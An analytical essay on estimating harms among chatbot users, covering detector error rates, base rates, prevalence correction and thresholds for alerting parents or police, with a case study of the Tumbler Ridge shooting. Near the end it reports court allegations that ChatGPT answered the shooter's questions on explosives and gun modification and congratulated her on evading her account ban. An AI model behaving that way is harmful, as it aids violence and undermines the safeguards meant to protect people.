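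Threat reports are a poor source for trends because companies select the cases. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. The study included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Complex operations probably leave more detail behind, so the study may overstate how common they are.

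### Making one year comparable with the next

Trends in user behaviour are hard to interpret because the people, the product and the measuring instrument all change together. This is especially true of a small change over a long period. If a company reports that dependence rose by a tenth in a year when it released four models and replaced its classifier, nobody can say what the figure means. But analysts can measure some kinds of drift and allow for them, so the trends still have some value.

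When a company changes its detector, it can measure the effect by keeping a fixed sample of conversations and rescoring it with each new version. Suppose the old detector flags 2% of conversations in spring and the new one flags 4% in autumn. If the new detector flags 3% of the spring conversations, it accounts for one of the two extra percentage points, and the other must come from a change in the users or the model. The company should also run the old detector on some of the autumn conversations, because the two versions may disagree more about new kinds of message. The fixed sample must be large enough to include a reasonable number of rare cases. It should preferably come from volunteers, because stored private chats can be disclosed in court or sold in a bankruptcy.

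Following the same users over time separates changes in their behaviour from changes in who uses the system. If the rate rises overall but not among the original users, newcomers probably account for the rise. However, the results can mislead when people leave. Suppose 20 of 100 users are dependent on a chatbot and ten of those 20 quit. The rate among the remaining 90 is 11%, down from 20%, although nobody who stayed has improved. Researchers therefore need to find out what happened to those who left, and to add a new group of users every few months so that the sample doesn't consist only of long-term users.

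The easiest remedy is to keep definitions stable. A company that wants to redefine dependence can report figures under both definitions for a year and publish the date of the change. But a fixed list of harms would miss new ones. Before the summer of 2025, few people would have thought to include grief over a withdrawn model. Analysts can keep a small set of fixed measures for comparing years and search separately for anything the set leaves out.

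These methods work less well for deliberate misuse. A company can learn little about how a detector performs on this year's scams by testing it on a reference sample of last year's, and it can't follow the same fraudsters over time if it bans their accounts as soon as it finds them.

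## How often detection is wrong, and when a warning justifies action

Keeping a detector and its definitions fixed makes figures comparable from year to year, but they may still be badly wrong. The rarer a harm is, the larger the share of a detector's flags that are false positives. The best-known estimates of distress among chatbot users concern very rare signs. They come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

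| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods, definitions and users change. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because they show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rates for its detectors. It doesn't appear to have published newer estimates for the three rows, although ChatGPT's user base has since grown by half. If the rates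 have held, the first row now represents 1.8 million people a week.

Press reports dropped some of the caveats. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* states that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. The figure seems to come from a test in which an automated grader approved 91% of the model's responses. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for that test, and it says that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use.

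Psychiatrists and psychologists also graded more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses for OpenAI, and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, Cohen's kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. Their agreement about responses doesn't show how accurately OpenAI identifies users in danger. But specialists who disagree this often about responses probably disagree about some users too, and OpenAI needs human judgments of users to check its detectors.

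Suicidal thinking is also common outside ChatGPT. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, roughly 5% of adults in recent years have reported serious thoughts of suicide in the previous 12 months, and between 1% and 2% have reported making a plan. These figures are far higher than OpenAI's, which cover a week rather than a year. If 1.5% of people plan suicide at some point in a year, and each does so for a single week, about 0.03% are planning it in any given week. If each does so for ten weeks, the figure is about 0.29%. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two.

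The comparison is also rough because the survey asks every respondent, whereas OpenAI can count only people who raise the subject with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and some are teenagers. The 0.15% figure therefore can't show whether ChatGPT's users are at more or less risk than other people, let alone whether ChatGPT affected that risk.

### One million users

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Suppose a company runs a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on one million users, 0.15% of whom are planning suicide.

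| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct. The detector wrongly flags just one harmless user in 100, but there are so many harmless users that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than seven to one. Those wrongly flagged might include a novelist writing a suicide scene or a nurse preparing a training course.

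The flag is still informative, because a flagged user is about 79 times as likely to be planning suicide as the average user. How much a flag can be trusted depends on the base rate, which is the prevalence of suicide planning in the group being screened. If a crisis service used the same detector on a group in which 5% were planning suicide, 83% of its flags would be right. A developer's report that 83% of a detector's flags were right in a clinic is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the general public.

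A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If the company ran another detector of the same quality on the 11,335 flagged users, and its errors were independent of the first one's, 1,215 real cases and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice the errors would overlap, because both detectors read the same text and a convincing fictional suicide scene may trigger both.

Human reviewers can judge context better, but there aren't enough of them. At ChatGPT's present size, this detector would flag 13.6 million users a week. If each reviewer handled 100 cases a day, OpenAI would need about 27,000 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's actual team as a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material.

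The company may also miss more cases than the table suggests, because the table assumes that it runs the detector on everyone. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators for a time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Cases in business accounts may also be missed. Mother Jones (2026) reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans whose terms largely keep their chats from OpenAI, and an AI industry source told the magazine there is "probably no visibility" into violent thoughts expressed there.

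### Correcting the count

An analyst who published the raw rate from this example would report that 1.13% of users were planning suicide, more than seven times the true figure. If the error rates are known, a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator can correct it. The raw rate is made up of real cases that the detector catches and harmless cases that it wrongly flags:

raw rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

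Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected prevalence is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.001335 ÷ 0.89, which is 0.15%. This matches the true prevalence because the analyst knows the specificity exactly. The next table shows what happens if the analyst assumes a specificity of 99% and is slightly wrong. The true prevalence is 0.15% in every row.

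| Real specificity | Users flagged per million | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 10,337 | 0.04% |
| 99.0% | 11,335 | 0.15% |
| 98.9% | 12,334 | 0.26% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity would nearly double the estimate or remove most of it, depending on its direction. If the specificity were 99.2%, the formula would give a negative number of suicidal users. Sensitivity matters much less, since the estimate would change only to 0.13% if sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%.

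Measuring a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require testing the detector on about 38,000 users known to be harmless. Even then, the estimate could be anywhere between the top and bottom rows of the table. That uncertainty is larger than OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania, so a company with such a detector couldn't say whether suicidal planning was more common than psychosis among its users.

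Reading a sample of the flagged conversations works better. If reviewers read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users and confirmed 119 as real cases, the company could estimate that 0.11% to 0.16% of all users were real cases that the detector had caught. It would still have to add the cases the detector had missed. These are hard to find because only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is a real case, so reading the conversations of 1,000 unflagged users would probably turn up none. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, provided that the reviewers judge correctly.

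### Uses that tolerate error

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does with the flags. It can be good enough for counting, because the analyst can estimate how many flags are wrong without knowing which ones. A company can also use flagged conversations to decide how its model should answer by default. If the new answers are gentler with people in distress and no less useful to novelists, the false positives do little damage.

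Offering a helpline number or suggesting a break by mistake does almost as little harm, since a user who doesn't need it can ignore it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. To measure the effect, the company would need to compare them with similar chats in which no reminder appeared.

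Errors matter far more when the company closes an account or calls the police, because each mistake then affects an identifiable person. If the company sent officers to all 11,335 flagged users, 88% of the visits would be to people who weren't planning suicide. Some of them would be frightened or humiliated, and other users who heard about the visits would stop confiding in the chatbot.

Alerting a parent falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that parents with an account linked to a teenager's may, in rare cases, receive a notice when OpenAI's system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers from a group run by the non-profit Common Sense Media received no alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more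 than a dozen new linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a total of two alerts across the 450 prompts. This doesn't mean the sensitivity was two in 450, since one alert might be enough for a whole series of prompts.

OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. If that is right, the system would tend to miss a teenager whose crisis came on suddenly.

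### When to act

A simple rule shows how the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine how sure a company should be. Let p be the probability that a person is in danger. Acting when there is no danger costs F, the cost of a false alarm. Failing to act when there is danger costs M, the cost of a miss. Assume for now that acting always prevents the harm. Then the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is better when:

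p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose that leaving a person who is planning suicide without help does 1,000 units of harm. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does 1 unit, and sending the police to someone who doesn't need them does 250. Showing the number is justified if the probability that the person is planning suicide is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, and sending the police is justified if it is above 250 ÷ 1,250, or 20%. A flag that is right 12% of the time therefore justifies showing the number but not sending the police.

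The harm counted for a miss should include only what the action would have prevented, so M has to be multiplied by the chance that the action works. Without this adjustment, a threshold of 0.1% would have the company show the helpline number to every user all the time, since 0.15% of them are planning suicide. That would be absurd, because the number usually doesn't change what happens.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Chance that it works | Harm it prevents on average | Threshold |
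|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 1 in 50 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Send the police | 250 | 1 in 2 | 500 | 33% |

The decisions stay the same, but both thresholds are now much higher. An action that seldom works needs stronger evidence, however terrible the harm.

The harm values used here are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the rule shows what they disagree about. With 7.4 false alarms for every real case, sending the police to every flagged user is justified only if a visit to a suicidal person does, on average, at least 7.4 times as much good as a needless visit does harm. Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, but would consider referring users who threatened other people.

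### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She went on to kill five children and an educator at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the Canada school shooter's account in June 2025, months before the attack, for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The account then went to human reviewers, and about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The detector had worked, but people at the company decided not to call the police because the case did not meet its threshold of a "credible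 and imminent" risk of physical harm to others. The company closed the account and told nobody outside.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting returning banned users, but it found this account only after the police had released her name. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police.

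The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". If OpenAI was already using them before the attack, it could have rechecked accounts it had banned under the old criteria, and might have found this account in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review.

Canadian ministers asked for direct contacts between OpenAI and the police. The company promised these, as well as better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Officials also vowed to make technology companies report threats, according to Mother Jones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. In September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The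 Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. It opened an investigation in June when the company didn't comply, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

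### Should OpenAI have called the police?

The best reason for an earlier report is that the police knew things OpenAI didn't. Officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken guns away. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers could justify only a 1% probability of an attack, and what the police knew multiplied the odds by ten. Combining the two would have given a probability of about 9%. Threat assessment specialists collect information from schools, relatives and the police because each usually has only part of it.

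The ban also undermines OpenAI's reliance on imminence. Waiting makes sense while someone can keep watching and act later if the danger grows. OpenAI gave up its best way of observing the user when it closed the account, so June was probably its last good chance to pass on what it knew. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

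However, the police already had several warnings and had returned the guns they had taken, though the attack was carried out with different guns. One more report, about violent scenarios typed into a chatbot, might have changed nothing. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that the police often mishandle the reports they receive.

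Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. This account is getting attention because of what its owner did, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned that summer or what became of the people behind them. Much of the worst evidence may also have come later. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), people who were at the school allege in court filings that Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns between June 2025 and the attack. They also quote ChatGPT congratulating her on getting round the ban. The plaintiffs chose the excerpts on which these allegations are based, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. If the allegations are accurate, the failure to detect the second account was at least as serious as the decision about the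 first, since reviewers in June couldn't have seen the later messages.

Under the threshold rule, the decision to report an account can depend on how often reports prevent attacks. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 accounts like this one in a year, five belong to people who will attack someone (so p is 0.5%), and an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police inquiry. If reporting a future attacker prevents the attack one time in 20, the threshold is 0.2% and OpenAI should report all 1,000 accounts. If it prevents the attack only one time in 200, the threshold is about 2% and OpenAI should report none of them without further evidence. Most people would accept that an attack is vastly worse than a needless inquiry. They are more likely to disagree about how often the police can do something useful with a report, and nobody has published the data to settle that.

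Based on public information, OpenAI should probably have contacted the police in June. Human reviewers had already examined the case, some were worried enough to argue for a referral, and the company would soon be unable to observe the user. A report to a trained threat assessment team would also have harmed an innocent user much less than sending armed officers to the door. But a report might not have saved anyone, and this case doesn't justify sending every automated flag to the police.

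### Acting provisionally on weak evidence

Regulators can apply the same rule to products that companies apply to users, and weaker evidence can justify a measure that does little harm if mistaken and is easy to reverse than can justify a drastic one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a companion app makes users seriously dependent by pleading with them to stay. If needlessly suspending that feature for six months would do 1 unit of harm and leaving a harmful feature in place would do 20, the threshold for suspension is 4.8%, so the regulator should suspend it. If needlessly banning the whole app would do 10 units of harm, the threshold for a ban is 33%, so the regulator should not ban it yet.

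A provisional measure is much more useful if it produces the missing evidence. The regulator could first have the company withdraw the feature from a random half of its users, then compare the two groups' sleep, time with friends and hours of use after three months. The regulator should state in advance which results would end or extend the measure, and set a date when it expires unless renewed. Otherwise the measure may stay in force only because nobody wants to take responsibility for lifting it.

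Regulators could also require companies to publish error rates with every prevalence estimate, and to let outside reviewers read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from users who consent. These requirements would have made OpenAI's 0.15% figure far easier to interpret.

A duty to report threats, as Canadian officials have proposed, needs carefully designed incentives. If a company is fined for each threat it fails to report but not for each innocent person it reports, its threshold for reporting falls almost to zero. The police would then receive thousands of weak reports and might overlook the serious ones. Canada could begin with a one-year trial in which companies send a specialist team only cases that human reviewers have examined. The team would record whether each report was new to the police, whether it led to any help or intervention, and whether it was a mistake. Legislators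 could then set the permanent threshold using the measured rate of false alarms and a rough estimate of how often reports help.
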